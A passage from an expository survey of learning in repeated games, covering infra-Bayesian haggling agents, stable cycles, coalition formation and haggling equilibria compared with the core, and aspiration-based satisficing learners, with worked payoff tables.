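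Chance also makes learning slower. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that, even for linear hypotheses, no learner can guarantee a total loss below order √T over T rounds, because these hypotheses include an ordinary bandit problem with that known limit. The average loss per round then shrinks like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it tenfold. In the toy model, where the loss is proportional to 1 − γ, a horizon a hundred times as long reduces it a hundredfold.

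Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient. Kosoy and Pathak give one that runs in polynomial time for a special linear case, and show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient method for them is very unlikely to exist. The simplest version of their algorithm closely resembles haggling. It chooses the arm with the highest promise under its current guess about which outcomes are possible, plays that arm for a block of rounds, and averages the results. If the average lies outside the guess, the algorithm widens the guess, which tends to lower the arms' promises. With a million rounds, each block lasts 10,000 rounds.

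All of these algorithms have guarantees that hold whether or not the adversary they face is also learning. Similarly, when one haggler plays another, Proposition 1 guarantees each of them the value of any hypothesis in its own set that the other's behaviour satisfies. It doesn't establish that either of them will satisfy a hypothesis better than ⊤.

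## Where haggling leads two players

A haggler changes its behaviour whenever one of its hypotheses fails, so two hagglers playing each other don't face fixed opponents. *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* makes two conjectures about where hagglers end up, one for games with a single efficient outcome and one for two-player games in general. Gabor supports the first with an informal argument and illustrates the second with examples.

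### Stable cycles

Play between the two agents eventually repeats itself, and proving this needs no conjecture. Each agent has finitely many hypotheses and never returns to a refuted one, so it eventually keeps one for good. From then on it follows a fixed policy, which assigns one action to each state of that hypothesis. If the two final hypotheses have N₁ and N₂ states, there are N₁ × N₂ combinations of states, and the current combination determines both actions and the next combination. Some combination must therefore recur, and from then on play repeats in what Gabor calls a stable cycle. If both hypotheses have 20 states, the cycle is at most 400 rounds long.

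In a stable cycle, each player's average payoff is at least its demand. This follows from the proof of Proposition 1, which shows that an agent following the optimal policy for a hypothesis gets at least the promised payoff over each repetition, as long as play agrees with the hypothesis. So if no course of play can meet both demands, at least one player will eventually refute its hypothesis and draw another. Once it runs out of hypotheses at that level of demand, it lowers its demand.

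The surviving hypotheses may be false. Suppose two players have settled on hunting stag, and player 1 holds the password hypothesis for "rabbit, stag". According to this hypothesis, player 1 could hunt a rabbit, enter the password again and find its partner hunting stag. In fact, hunting a rabbit even once would refute the partner's hypothesis, and the partner would start searching again. Player 1 never finds this out because it never leaves the cycle. Players in a self-confirming equilibrium can be wrong in the same way.

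### Games with one efficient outcome

Gabor calls a game with a single efficient outcome a generalised stag hunt. That outcome gives every player its highest payoff, since otherwise there would be a second efficient outcome that some player liked better. The players therefore agree from the start on what to demand, and only have to act on it at the same time. Gabor conjectures that they will, with probability 1 in the limit, under the following conditions:

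- Every player follows the haggling algorithm. There can be any number of players.
- Player i's hypotheses are sharp infra-RDPs with at most Nᵢ states.
- There is a fixed α, presumably positive, such that the total prior weight of each player's password hypotheses exceeds α as Nᵢ grows.
- The passwords vary enough in length. Gabor does not specify how much is enough.
- The largest of the Nᵢ goes to infinity.

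A short run shows how players can find each other. Suppose player 1 first draws the password "rabbit" and player 2 draws "stag, rabbit".

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Rabbit, completing its password | Stag | Nothing refuted |
| 1 | Stag | Rabbit, completing its password | Player 1's hypothesis fails; it draws "rabbit, rabbit, rabbit" |
| 2 | Rabbit | Stag | Player 2's hypothesis fails; it draws "rabbit, rabbit" |
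| 3 | Rabbit | Rabbit | Nothing refuted |
| 4 | Rabbit, completing its password | Rabbit, completing its password | Nothing refuted |
| 5 onwards | Stag | Stag | Both hypotheses hold |

Round 2 also refutes player 2's hypothesis for the one-letter password "rabbit", because player 2 had hunted a rabbit in round 1 and then hunted stag alone. Agents therefore lose some passwords they never chose to try. They don't always have to finish together, because neither hypothesis fails if one player finishes early and the other has only "stag" left to enter.

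Gabor supports the conjecture by estimating how long this search takes. An agent draws a password hypothesis at least a fraction α of the time, so Gabor expects it to try a new password about once every Nᵢ/α rounds. Let τ be Nᵢ/α, rounded up, for the player with the largest Nᵢ, and divide time into windows of τ rounds. In each window, each player finishes a password at one of τ positions, which varies randomly between windows because the passwords differ in length. If both players ever finish at the same position in the same window, they will hunt stag from then on.

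With 20 states and α = 0.2, τ is 100, and two players have 100² = 10,000 combinations of positions. Each player has about a million passwords of up to 19 letters. If the positions were independent and evenly spread, the players would have a 1% chance of meeting in each window. They would meet after 100 windows (10,000 rounds) on average, and the chance of missing each other for 1,000 windows would be less than 1 in 20,000. Each extra state doubles the number of passwords but adds only 5 to τ, which is why Gabor expects large hypothesis sets to be enough.

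In the stag hunt, a player can average 2 only if both players hunt stag in every round of the cycle. The outcome is therefore efficient if even one player keeps a hypothesis with a demand of 2 forever.

This can happen even under the conjecture's conditions as written, which require only the largest Nᵢ to go to infinity. The argument works only if the smallest Nᵢ is large too. A player limited to 5 states has 31 passwords. If its partner has 20 states, each of the 31 attempts has about a 1% chance of success, and there is about a 73% chance that all of them fail. The player then falls back on ⊤ and hunts rabbits, and its partner eventually does the same.

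The argument also needs a stronger condition on α, because this one applies to the prior before play begins, while agents draw from the hypotheses that remain. A player that puts most of its password weight on short passwords will use these up early, and may then draw passwords with probability much lower than α.

### Falling demands in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the hypothesis that the other player always cooperates is simple enough for both agents to have it. Both therefore start by demanding 3 and defect, and each agent's defection refutes the other's hypothesis. They move on to hypotheses that promise 3 in most rounds, then to ones that promise less.

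Gabor plots the two demands as a point that starts at (3, 3) and moves down and to the left until it reaches the rhombus of feasible payoffs. More precisely, the players have a chance of settling once some feasible pair of payoffs gives each at least its demand. If player 1 demands x and player 2 demands y, this means that

x + 2y ≤ 6 and 2x + y ≤ 6.

In every cell of the payoff table, player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's is at most 6, so this also holds for any average over the cells. The second inequality follows in the same way.

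| Player 1's demand | Player 2's demand | Compatible? | Play that meets both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | No | None |
| 2.25 | 2.25 | No | None |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Both always cooperate |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | Yes | Player 1 always cooperates; player 2 defects in every fourth round |
| 1 | 2.5 | Yes | Player 1 always cooperates; player 2 defects in every second round |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Both always defect, among others |

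If the players concede at the same rate, their demands first become compatible at 2 each. Gabor finds it plausible that they then start cooperating at the same time, provided they have enough passwords leading to mutual cooperation.

A player with fewer ambitious hypotheses concedes faster. Suppose player 1's demand has dropped to 1.5 by the time player 2's reaches 2.25. Player 1 tries passwords that should get player 2 to cooperate in three rounds out of four, as long as player 1 always cooperates. Player 2 tries passwords that should get player 1 to always cooperate, as long as player 2 defects only in every fourth round. If they settle there, player 1 averages 2 × ¾ = 1.5 and player 2 averages 2 × ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 2.25. The outcome is efficient, but compared with mutual cooperation, player 1 loses 0.5 and player 2 gains only 0.25. Player 2 does better because it conceded more slowly, which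 may tempt players to concede slowly on purpose.

If player 1 has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than player 2, its demand can drop to 1 while player 2 still demands more than 2.5. Player 1 might then settle on the hypothesis that player 2 cooperates every second round if player 1 always cooperates, which would lead to payoffs of (1, 2.5). It might instead draw ⊤, which is simpler, cannot be refuted, and guarantees player 1 at least as much. Player 1 then defects forever, every hypothesis under which player 2 could get more than 1 eventually fails, and both players end up with 1. Gabor considers this outcome more probable than (1, 2.5).

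*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes a different route to mutual defection. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has several efficient equilibria that favour different players. If each player insists on its own favourite and punishes anything else with grim trigger, both can end up defecting forever. Hagglers can escape such a conflict by lowering their demands, but they get stuck in mutual defection if one of them lowers its demand too far.

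### Two friends and two pubs

Gabor's third example, the Schelling Pub game, is a version of battle of the sexes in which two friends choose between pubs. Each would rather have company in the other's favourite than sit alone in its own. The following payoffs fit this description:

| | Friend 2 goes to X | Friend 2 goes to Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Friend 1 goes to X** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Friend 1 goes to Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

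Both friends start by demanding 3. Their payoffs add up to 5 when they meet and to less when they don't, so their demands become compatible once they total 5. If they concede equally, they end up alternating between the pubs and averaging 2.5 each. If friend 1 concedes faster, they might meet at Y three times out of four, for average payoffs of 2.25 and 2.75.

In this game, by contrast, friend 1 can run out of ambitious hypotheses and still get its highest possible payoff, 3. If it falls back on ⊤, it goes to X every time, because X has the best guaranteed payoff, 1. Friend 2 then can't average more than 2, so all its hypotheses that promise more eventually fail. If friend 2 still has a password hypothesis under which friend 1 always goes to X, that hypothesis will hold the first time friend 2 tries it. The friends then meet at X forever, and friend 1 gets 3.

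If one player takes the cautious action in the prisoner's dilemma, the other can do no better than its own guaranteed payoff, whereas in the pub game the other can still get a payoff worth accepting.

### Simple outcomes and Schelling points

When several outcomes are equally good, people often pick the one that stands out, known as a Schelling point. In Gabor's example, three players each put the letters A, B and C in order and win a prize if all three orders match. Most people choose ABC. Gabor argues that hagglers will tend to do the same if they have a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

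This happens because of the weighted draw in step 3 of the algorithm. Suppose each of three agents gives half of its password weight to passwords that lead to ABC and a tenth to passwords for each of the other five orders. When all three finish a password at the same moment, the probability that they all expect ABC is 1/8, and the probability that they all expect the same one of the other orders is 5/1000. About 96% of their agreements are therefore on ABC, although each agent gave it only half the weight.

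A hypothesis that ends in ABC needs no fewer states than one that ends in CAB, so the number of states cannot explain why ABC would have more weight. The preference has to come from how the prior describes the actions, and all the agents must describe them in a similar way.

The algorithm also puts reward before simplicity, because it compares demands before it draws. In the pub game, always meeting at X is simpler than alternating, but friend 2 won't try that while any of its unrefuted hypotheses promises a reward above 2.

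### The conjecture for two-player games

Gabor's second conjecture is that in the stable cycle of a two-player game, either the outcome is close to efficient, or one player gets only the payoff its cautious strategy guarantees and the other plays a best response to that strategy. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example of the second case, so the conjecture does not imply that the players will cooperate there. In her review of the post, Kosoy likewise describes an efficient outcome as typical for two players but not certain.

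The conjecture is false as stated, because it sets no conditions on the players' hypotheses. Suppose each player in the stag hunt has only two hypotheses: ⊤, and "the other alternates between stag and rabbit as long as I do". Under the second, the optimal policy is to alternate, which yields an average of 1.5. Both players adopt this hypothesis in the first round, alternate in step and average 1.5 forever. That is well below 2, but above each player's guarantee of 1.

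In the pub game, if both friends have only ⊤, friend 1 always goes to X and friend 2 always goes to Y. Each gets 1, but friend 2 is not playing a best response, since it would get 2 at X. Both friends do worse than in any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, which would give each at least its minimax payoff of 1.5. Agents in the toy model cannot randomise, so they can guarantee themselves only 1.

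These sets are much less rich than the ones Gabor has in mind, so a repaired conjecture would probably need a condition on password weights, as in the stag hunt. Even then, it is not obvious that nothing lies between the two forms. For example, two prisoners might use up their passwords for mutual cooperation, lower their demands to 1.5 each and settle on cooperating every second round.

### Where the argument could break

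Proposition 1 cannot close these gaps by itself. It applies to a hypothesis that is true of the opponent. But a password hypothesis about another haggler is true only if that haggler happens to adopt a matching hypothesis at the right time. Before play starts, ⊤ may be the only hypothesis that is sure to hold. Kosoy has acknowledged that haggling looks more like trial and error than like learning how another mind works.

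Proposition 1 is enough in the special case where the two prisoners are exact copies that also make the same random draws, so they always act alike. The hypothesis "the other cooperates whenever I do" is then true, has a single state and lets a player secure a payoff of 2. If it is in their set, Proposition 1 guarantees each copy 2 in the limit, the most that two players who always act alike can get. The conjectures are about agents that draw independently, which have no such guarantee.

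Gabor points out a difficulty with games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' demands start out incompatible. By the time the demands become compatible, the players may have used up many of the passwords they need. For example, a player that cooperates twice in a row while the other defects refutes the hypothesis that the password "cooperate" leads to mutual cooperation. Long passwords are safer, since a player that picks its actions by coin toss has only about a one in a thousand chance of entering a particular ten-letter password in its next ten moves. But both players must first refute all their more ambitious hypotheses, which may take a very long time. If 1% of a million passwords survived, the remaining 10,000 would still be plenty for the search described above, provided the players kept drawing them often enough. The post gives no estimate of the share that survives.

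Two players can also make compatible demands while holding incompatible hypotheses. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can demand 2 because it expects mutual cooperation, or because it expects to defect forever while the other cooperates every second round. In the second case, the other player would average ½. Gabor's condition counts all passwords with the right payoff, but only those that lead to matching behaviour help.

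Gabor notes that players in the prisoner's dilemma must also keep their cycles in step after finishing their passwords together. In the cycle with payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25, player 2's defection can come in any of four rounds. If each player is equally likely to expect any of the four, they agree only a quarter of the time, and otherwise player 1's hypothesis fails. Mutual cooperation avoids this problem because every round is the same. Players may therefore miss the complicated compromises and keep lowering their demands until they reach a simple one.

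To fix this, Gabor proposes adding relaxed password hypotheses, which allow small deviations that leave the value unchanged. One could be "after the password, the other defects at most once in every block of four rounds, as long as I cooperate". Its value is still 1.5, but player 2 can choose which of the four rounds to defect in. Gabor hopes that there are enough relaxed hypotheses for the players to settle.

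An unequal cycle can fail if the password is too short. Suppose player 1's password is "defect", followed by the cycle that gives it an average of 1.5 per round. In the round when player 2 is due to defect, player 1 can defect instead of cooperating, then enter the password again and restart the cycle. This guarantees it 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 every five rounds, an average of 1.6, so it won't play its part of the efficient cycle. If the password has three or more letters, following the cycle is better.

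The conjectures also cover only where play ends up, and the players may not get there soon enough to benefit much. At γ = 0.9999, the first 10,000 rounds carry 63% of the total weight, so two stag hunters who need that long to coordinate benefit from it only in the rounds that carry the remaining 37%.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of either conjecture or a simulation of two hagglers. The post lists formal proofs first among future work. The closest recent experiments are Kang's, but they test whether play approaches a Nash equilibrium, not whether it is efficient. The stag hunt would be the easiest game to simulate, since all its password hypotheses are small machines with the same demand. A simulation could test whether players need about τ² rounds to meet, and measure how many passwords they lose by accident before then.

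## Where haggling leads three or more players

Two hagglers lower their demands until some course of play satisfies both demands, so they should stop at or near the Pareto frontier of feasible payoffs. In a larger game, some players can settle without the rest, and the outcome is no longer expected to be efficient. In *Infra-Bayesian Haggling*, Gabor argues that a set of players can form a coalition once they can guarantee every member its current demand, whatever the outsiders do.

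Suppose player 1's hypothesis is that player 2 will do its part of a joint strategy as long as player 1 does the same. The hypothesis doesn't constrain player 3. If player 2 holds the matching hypothesis, and the strategy meets both players' demands whatever player 3 does, then player 3 can never refute either hypothesis, so players 1 and 2 keep them forever.

### Splitting a cake

In Gabor's cake-splitting game, each of three players names one of the others in every round. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 1/3.

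All three start by demanding 5/12, the highest payoff in the game. These demands add up to 5/4 of a cake, so no course of play can meet all of them, but any two players can meet theirs by naming each other. Suppose each player begins with the hypothesis that one of the others will name it back, and picks which one by coin toss. In six of the eight possible combinations, two players name each other and lock in immediately. The third tries its other possible partner and then any passwords it has, but all of these hypotheses fail and it ends up with ⊤, which guarantees it 0.

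In the other two combinations, the players name each other in a circle. For example, player 1 names player 2, player 2 names player 3 and player 3 names player 1. Everyone gets 1/3, which is less than they demand, so all three hypotheses fail and the search continues. The players would settle for the circle only after every hypothesis with a higher promised payoff had failed.

The pair's outcome is efficient, because nobody can get more than 5/12 and the third player can gain only at the pair's expense. But Gabor points out that trying to pair up is a poor policy for the group. If all three are equally likely to be left out, each expects ⅔ × 5/12 = 5/18, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 they would get by avoiding pairs. A player who alone stopped trying to pair up would get 0, because the other two would name each other.

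### Alice, Bob and Charlie

In Gabor's other example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3 in every round. They end up with an outcome that is worse for all three than another they could have reached.

| Requests (Alice, Bob, Charlie) | Payoffs |
| --- | --- |
| 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2, 2, anything | 2, 2, 0 |
| Any other combination | 0, 0, 0 |

All three begin by asking for 3 and get nothing. If they lower their demands at similar rates, Alice and Bob eventually both ask for 2. This gives them 2 each whatever Charlie does, so they stop haggling. Charlie later lowers its demand to 1, which would have given everyone more if Alice and Bob were still asking for 3. Because they now ask for 2, Charlie gets 0 forever.

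Which arrangement forms first depends on how fast Charlie concedes relative to Alice and Bob. The three players can also alternate between the first two rows of the table, which gives everyone an average of 2. More generally, a mixture of these rows can meet demands of a from Alice, a from Bob and c from Charlie if a + c is at most 4. Alice and Bob can meet their own demands without Charlie once a is at most 2. So if Charlie concedes faster than they do, a three-way arrangement becomes possible first. For example, three rounds of (3, 3, 1) for every round of (1, 1, 3) meet demands of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. If Charlie concedes more slowly, Alice and Bob settle into a two-way arrangement first.

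If the players concede at equal rates, both arrangements become possible when all demands reach 2. Gabor's prediction of (2, 2, 0) is still plausible, because the pair needs only two players to repeat one action together, while the alternation needs three players to keep in step. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the player who conceded more slowly got the larger share, but here Charlie can end up with nothing by conceding slowly.

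### What a coalition can guarantee

Gabor gives two definitions of the payoffs that a coalition C can guarantee. In both, the members choose a joint random strategy, and a list of payoffs v, one for each member, counts as guaranteed if every member i gets at least vᵢ on average. They differ in what the outsiders can do:

- For U_C, the outsiders may use any joint random strategy, but their random draws are independent of the coalition's.
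- For U′_C, the outsiders may also match their actions to the coalition's, round by round.

Suppose two couriers must travel together by the north or the south road, and a robber watches one of the roads. Each courier gets 1 if they get through and 0 if they don't. If they toss a coin each time, they get through half the time wherever the robber goes, so ½ each is in U_C. It isn't in U′_C, because a robber who can match the couriers' choices always watches the road they take.

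Gabor uses U′_C because the hagglers in her model are deterministic. Two hagglers who wanted to divide their trips between the roads would have to follow a fixed cycle, such as alternating north and south, and a robber who knew the cycle could meet them every time. Gabor suggests that more sophisticated learners might use cryptography to coordinate, which would let them achieve any payoffs in U_C.

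U′_C is also easy to calculate. One finds the worst payoff each member could get under each joint action of the coalition, then averages these payoffs over the coalition's cycle. The two definitions give the same result in both of Gabor's examples, because the pair that locks in secures its payoffs with fixed actions.

### Haggling equilibrium

Once a coalition has locked in, the remaining players can keep a hypothesis only if it fits the coalition's cycle. They are in effect playing a smaller game, in which another coalition may form. Its members can time their actions to fit the cycles already running. Gabor expects this process to end with the players divided into coalitions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, formed in that order, such that for each coalition Cₘ:

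- Its members' average payoffs are ones that they can guarantee, in the sense of U′, given the strategies of the coalitions before it.
- No group within Cₘ, including Cₘ as a whole, could guarantee all its own members strictly more, given those same strategies.

In her review of *Infra-Bayesian Haggling*, Kosoy calls such a state a haggling equilibrium.

The second condition holds because demands fall gradually. Just before Cₘ locks in, its members are demanding slightly more than they will get. If a group within Cₘ could guarantee its members more than that, it would already have locked in. The same reasoning doesn't apply to groups that include players outside Cₘ, whose demands may still be too high. So Alice and Bob can settle for 2 even though all three players could do better together.

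In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a haggling equilibrium. Player 1 forms a coalition by itself and defects, which guarantees it a payoff of 1, and player 2 then gets 1 from its best reply. If the two formed a single coalition, mutual defection would fail the second condition, because both would do better by cooperating. The other haggling equilibria are the efficient outcomes that give each player at least 1. The wasteful equilibrium at 1.1 each, which the folk theorem allows, is not a haggling equilibrium.

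### Comparison with Nash equilibrium and the core

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve by agreement. It tests an outcome against changes by groups as well as by single players. Its best-known solution is the core, which *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) defines as the set of feasible outcomes that no group blocks. A group blocks an outcome if it has an alternative that gives every member strictly more. The table applies this definition to Gabor's examples, using U′_C for what a group can achieve.

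| Outcome | Average payoffs | Efficient? | Nash equilibrium of the repeated game? | In the core? | Haggling equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cake: two players name each other | 5/12, 5/12, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cake: names run in a circle | 1/3 each | Yes | Yes, if γ ≥ 1/5 | No | No |
| Cake: everyone names at random | 7/24 each | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie ask for 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
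| They alternate between 3, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They ask for 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alice and Bob ask for 2 | 2, 2, 0 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| They ask for 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the cake game, a threat can make the circle a Nash equilibrium. A player who leaves the circle by naming back the player who named it gets 5/12 once, but then the other two name each other forever and it gets 0. The threat deters a single player from leaving, but any two players can guarantee themselves more than 1/3 each by leaving together. The core and haggling equilibrium therefore both exclude the circle and leave only the three outcomes in which two players keep naming each other.

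The core and the haggling equilibria differ in the other game. The core excludes (2, 2, 0) because all three players would prefer (3, 3, 1), but it is still a haggling equilibrium, which need not withstand a change that requires Charlie's help. Even (0, 0, 0) is a haggling equilibrium if each player forms a coalition by itself, since none of them can guarantee more than 0 alone. Hagglers would reach (0, 0, 0) only if all three ran out of more optimistic hypotheses before any of them met.

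The agreement in the cake game also depends on the players being unable to share their payoffs. Suppose any two players could divide 5/6 of a cake as they liked, all three could divide a whole cake, and a player alone got nothing. The core would then be empty, because every pair would need at least 5/6 between them to prevent blocking, which requires 5/4 of a cake in total.

Vohra and Ray avoid this problem by letting a group threaten to leave only with a division that it would itself settle on by the same bargaining rule. Among the divisions that no such threat blocks, the rule maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Two equally placed players would split their 5/6 evenly, so a player who is left out cannot tempt one of them away with more than 5/12. The rule then gives two players 5/12 each and the third 1/6, which uses the whole cake.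 Vohra and Ray prove that, under a mild condition on bargaining weights, their rule has an efficient solution whenever players can transfer payoffs freely and the whole group can earn at least as much as its parts.

### Does an efficient haggling equilibrium always exist?

Haggling can stop at an inefficient outcome, but both of Gabor's examples also have an efficient haggling equilibrium. Kosoy asks whether every game has one. She says that every two-player game does, but that she doesn't know the answer in general. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an answer.

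Suppose two players each play the action with the best worst case. The result is either efficient or can be replaced by an efficient outcome that is at least as good for both. Neither player can guarantee itself more alone, and the two cannot both get more together, so this outcome is a haggling equilibrium with a single coalition. The same reasoning works for any number of players if the core is not empty. Any improvement on a core outcome that makes nobody worse off is also in the core, so the core contains an efficient outcome, and all the players can form one coalition that agrees on it.

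Only games with an empty core are left, and a small example suggests that the answer is no if one takes the definition literally. In each round, three players can each choose a partner or back one of three joint plans. If two players choose each other, the payoffs are as follows:

| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

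Each joint plan corresponds to one of these rows. If all three players back a plan, everyone gets 0.1 more than in its row. In all other cases everyone gets 0.

Suppose first that all three players form a single coalition. Their average payoffs add up to at most 5.3, so at least one player gets less than 2. By symmetry, let this be player 2. Players 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves 3 and 2 respectively, so they block the outcome unless player 1 already gets at least 3. Players 2 and 3 can do the same, so they block it unless player 3 already gets at least 2. But player 1 can average 3 only if at least nine rounds in ten follow the first row or its plan, and player 3 then averages at most 0.4. So some pair always blocks the outcome.

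If the players don't form a single coalition, one of them gets 0. A player that locks in alone first can guarantee only 0, so by the definition it gets 0. A pair that locks in first must choose each other in every round, which leaves the third player with 0. Both outcomes are inefficient, because the joint plans would give everyone more. The game has haggling equilibria, such as (3, 2, 0), but none is efficient.

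Vohra and Ray reach a similar conclusion in a different model, where groups bargain internally and compete with each other. They find that threats to break away can make every efficient division of the players into groups unviable. But their groups make binding agreements and respond to what other groups actually do, while hagglers guard against the worst that outsiders could do, so their result doesn't settle Kosoy's question.

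The example depends on the condition that a coalition's members get only what they can guarantee. In the pub game, a friend who always went to X could guarantee only 1 but got 3. If the definition allowed members to get more than they can guarantee, player 3 could lock in alone on backing the plan for players 1 and 2, since every action guarantees it 0. Players 1 and 2 would then do best to back the plan too, giving the efficient payoffs (3.1, 2.1, 0.1).

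## Fourth position: design learning rules that aim at efficient outcomes

Gabor and Kosoy hope that efficient outcomes will follow from a general way of learning about the world. Other researchers first decide which outcome they want when learners meet, then look for a rule that produces it. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, argue that a rule should reach a Pareto-efficient outcome when it plays against itself, and that selfish opponents should not be able to exploit it. They had worked with robots that needed a common resource and all suffered if each tried to dominate it. The designer of such robots can install a suitable rule in all of them, whether or not it follows from a theory of rational belief.

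### Keep what is good enough

The rule that Stimpson and Goodrich use goes back to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means searching until one finds an option that is good enough. A player has an aspiration α, the payoff it currently regards as good enough, and repeats three steps:

1. Play an action and receive a payoff r.
2. If r is at least α, play the same action in the next round. Otherwise, draw the next action at random from all the available ones.
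3. Change the aspiration to λα + (1 − λ)r, where λ is a number just below 1.

Suppose two such players meet in the prisoner's dilemma with aspirations of 2.5 and λ = 0.9, so that each payoff pulls the aspiration a tenth of the way towards it. One possible run is:

| Round | Aspirations | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.50, 2.50 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both draw again |
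| 1 | 2.35, 2.35 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 | Player 1 keeps defecting; player 2 draws again |
| 2 | 2.42, 2.12 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both draw again |
| 3 | 2.27, 2.00 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 | Player 2 keeps defecting; player 1 draws again |
| 4 | 2.05, 2.10 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both draw again |
| 5 | 1.94, 1.99 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | Both cooperate from now on |

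Players who choose at random average 1.5 in this game, so aspirations that start high drift into the range between 1 and 2. In that range, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, and they need eight rounds on average to reach it. If λ is 0.99 and both aspirations are 1.5, neither can leave the range within 40 rounds, and the players have about a 99% chance of reaching mutual cooperation in that time. If λ is 0.9, four rounds of being exploited are enough to push a player's aspiration below 1, where mutual defection satisfies it. This is why the results about such rules require aspirations to move slowly.

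A haggler's demand can only fall, while an aspiration also rises after good payoffs. The aspiration learner needs much less information, because it uses only its own actions and payoffs and doesn't need to know that there is another player. But it settles on a single action, so two such learners can't take turns. In the pub game they end up meeting at the same pub every time, and the friend whose aspiration falls to 2 first usually gets 2. Kosoy's review of *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* cites a 2013 paper by Crandall and Goodrich on aspiration-based algorithms as an example of "somewhat similar ideas".

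The outcome also depends on the players' initial aspirations and actions. If both begin with aspirations of 0.8 and defect in the first round, their payoff of 1 satisfies them and they defect forever. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) analysed the rule for games with two players and two actions, and avoided this problem by occasionally changing the aspirations at random. In their version, a disappointed player switches with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short. They proved that if aspirations move slowly enough and the random changes are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

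### More players and hostile opponents

Stimpson and Goodrich tested the rule in a larger social dilemma, where each player divides M units between a private goal and a group goal. Each player gets 1 if everyone gives everything to the group and 0 if nobody gives anything, but a player always gains by giving less, whatever the others do. They ran 500 games for each setting. Two players with initial aspirations between 1.5 and 2 earned close to the cooperative payoff, and their average declined only gradually as M rose to 20, mainly because they settled on outcomes near full cooperation. With ten players and moderate M, the average fell towards 0.5, the payoff from choosing at random.

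The alternatives did worse with two players. Stimpson and Goodrich also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past payoffs, in 200 runs for each group size. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) summarises the results as 40% cooperation with two players, 35% with three and 20% with ten. Learners that form beliefs about the others' moves did not adapt, because giving less has the same advantage in this game whatever they believe. Five of them with M = 3 averaged 0.5 when they ignored their payoff estimates, 0.36 when they followed them loosely and 0.012 when they followed them closely.

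Crandall and Goodrich extend the analysis to all games with finitely many actions. They call an outcome efficient if no single combination of actions gives every player clearly more, so the comparison ignores what players could get by taking turns. In every two-player game, slow learners very probably reach such an outcome if their aspirations start in a certain range. With more players, there may be no such range. The game of Alice, Bob and Charlie illustrates why. Once Alice's and Bob's aspirations are at or below 2, a single round in which both ask for 2 satisfies them permanently, whatever Charlie does. Crandall and Goodrich call this a collusion event. The three players could instead reach payoffs of 3, 3 and 1 if Charlie's aspiration fell to 1 while Alice's and Bob's were still above 2.

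Games without any suitable range seem to be rare. Among the three-player, two-action games that Crandall and Goodrich generated at random, 2.62% had no suitable range when there were two possible payoffs, and 0.38% had none when there were ten. Every game they generated with four or more actions had a suitable range. But randomly generated games may not resemble the games that people care about, and the players still have to start from aspirations that lead into the right range.

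The rule can also be exploited. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's examples, the learner can play A, which yields 4 or −9 depending on the opponent, or B, which yields 3 or 2 and so guarantees at least 2. An opponent who can foresee the learner's moves first lets it earn 3 from B, which raises its aspiration above 2, and then switches so that B yields only 2. Because 2 is now below its aspiration, the learner starts choosing at random, and each time it chooses A the opponent makes sure that it gets −9. When its aspiration has dropped far enough for B to satisfy it again, the opponent starts over. Crandall and Goodrich call this "pumping". The losses shrink as λ approaches 1 and the aspiration changes more slowly, but slow learning is not always safe. If there is also an action that yields 1.8 or 1, the learner may settle on it while its aspiration is low and never return to B.

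To close this gap, they propose a variant called SALT, which learns to shift its aspirations towards payoffs that have proved high. They report a proof that SALT earns nearly its maximin payoff against any opponent, and find that it reaches efficient outcomes in most games when it plays against itself. But they define the maximin payoff over fixed actions, not randomized ones, so SALT is guaranteed only −1 in matching pennies.

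### Rules that nobody gains by abandoning

Even a rule that performs well against itself may be a bad choice for an individual designer. Suppose friend 2 in the pub game is an aspiration learner. If friend 1 goes to X every time, friend 2's aspiration falls until a payoff of 2 is enough, and the two meet at X forever. Friend 1 gets 3 without learning anything, so its designer has no reason to install an aspiration rule.

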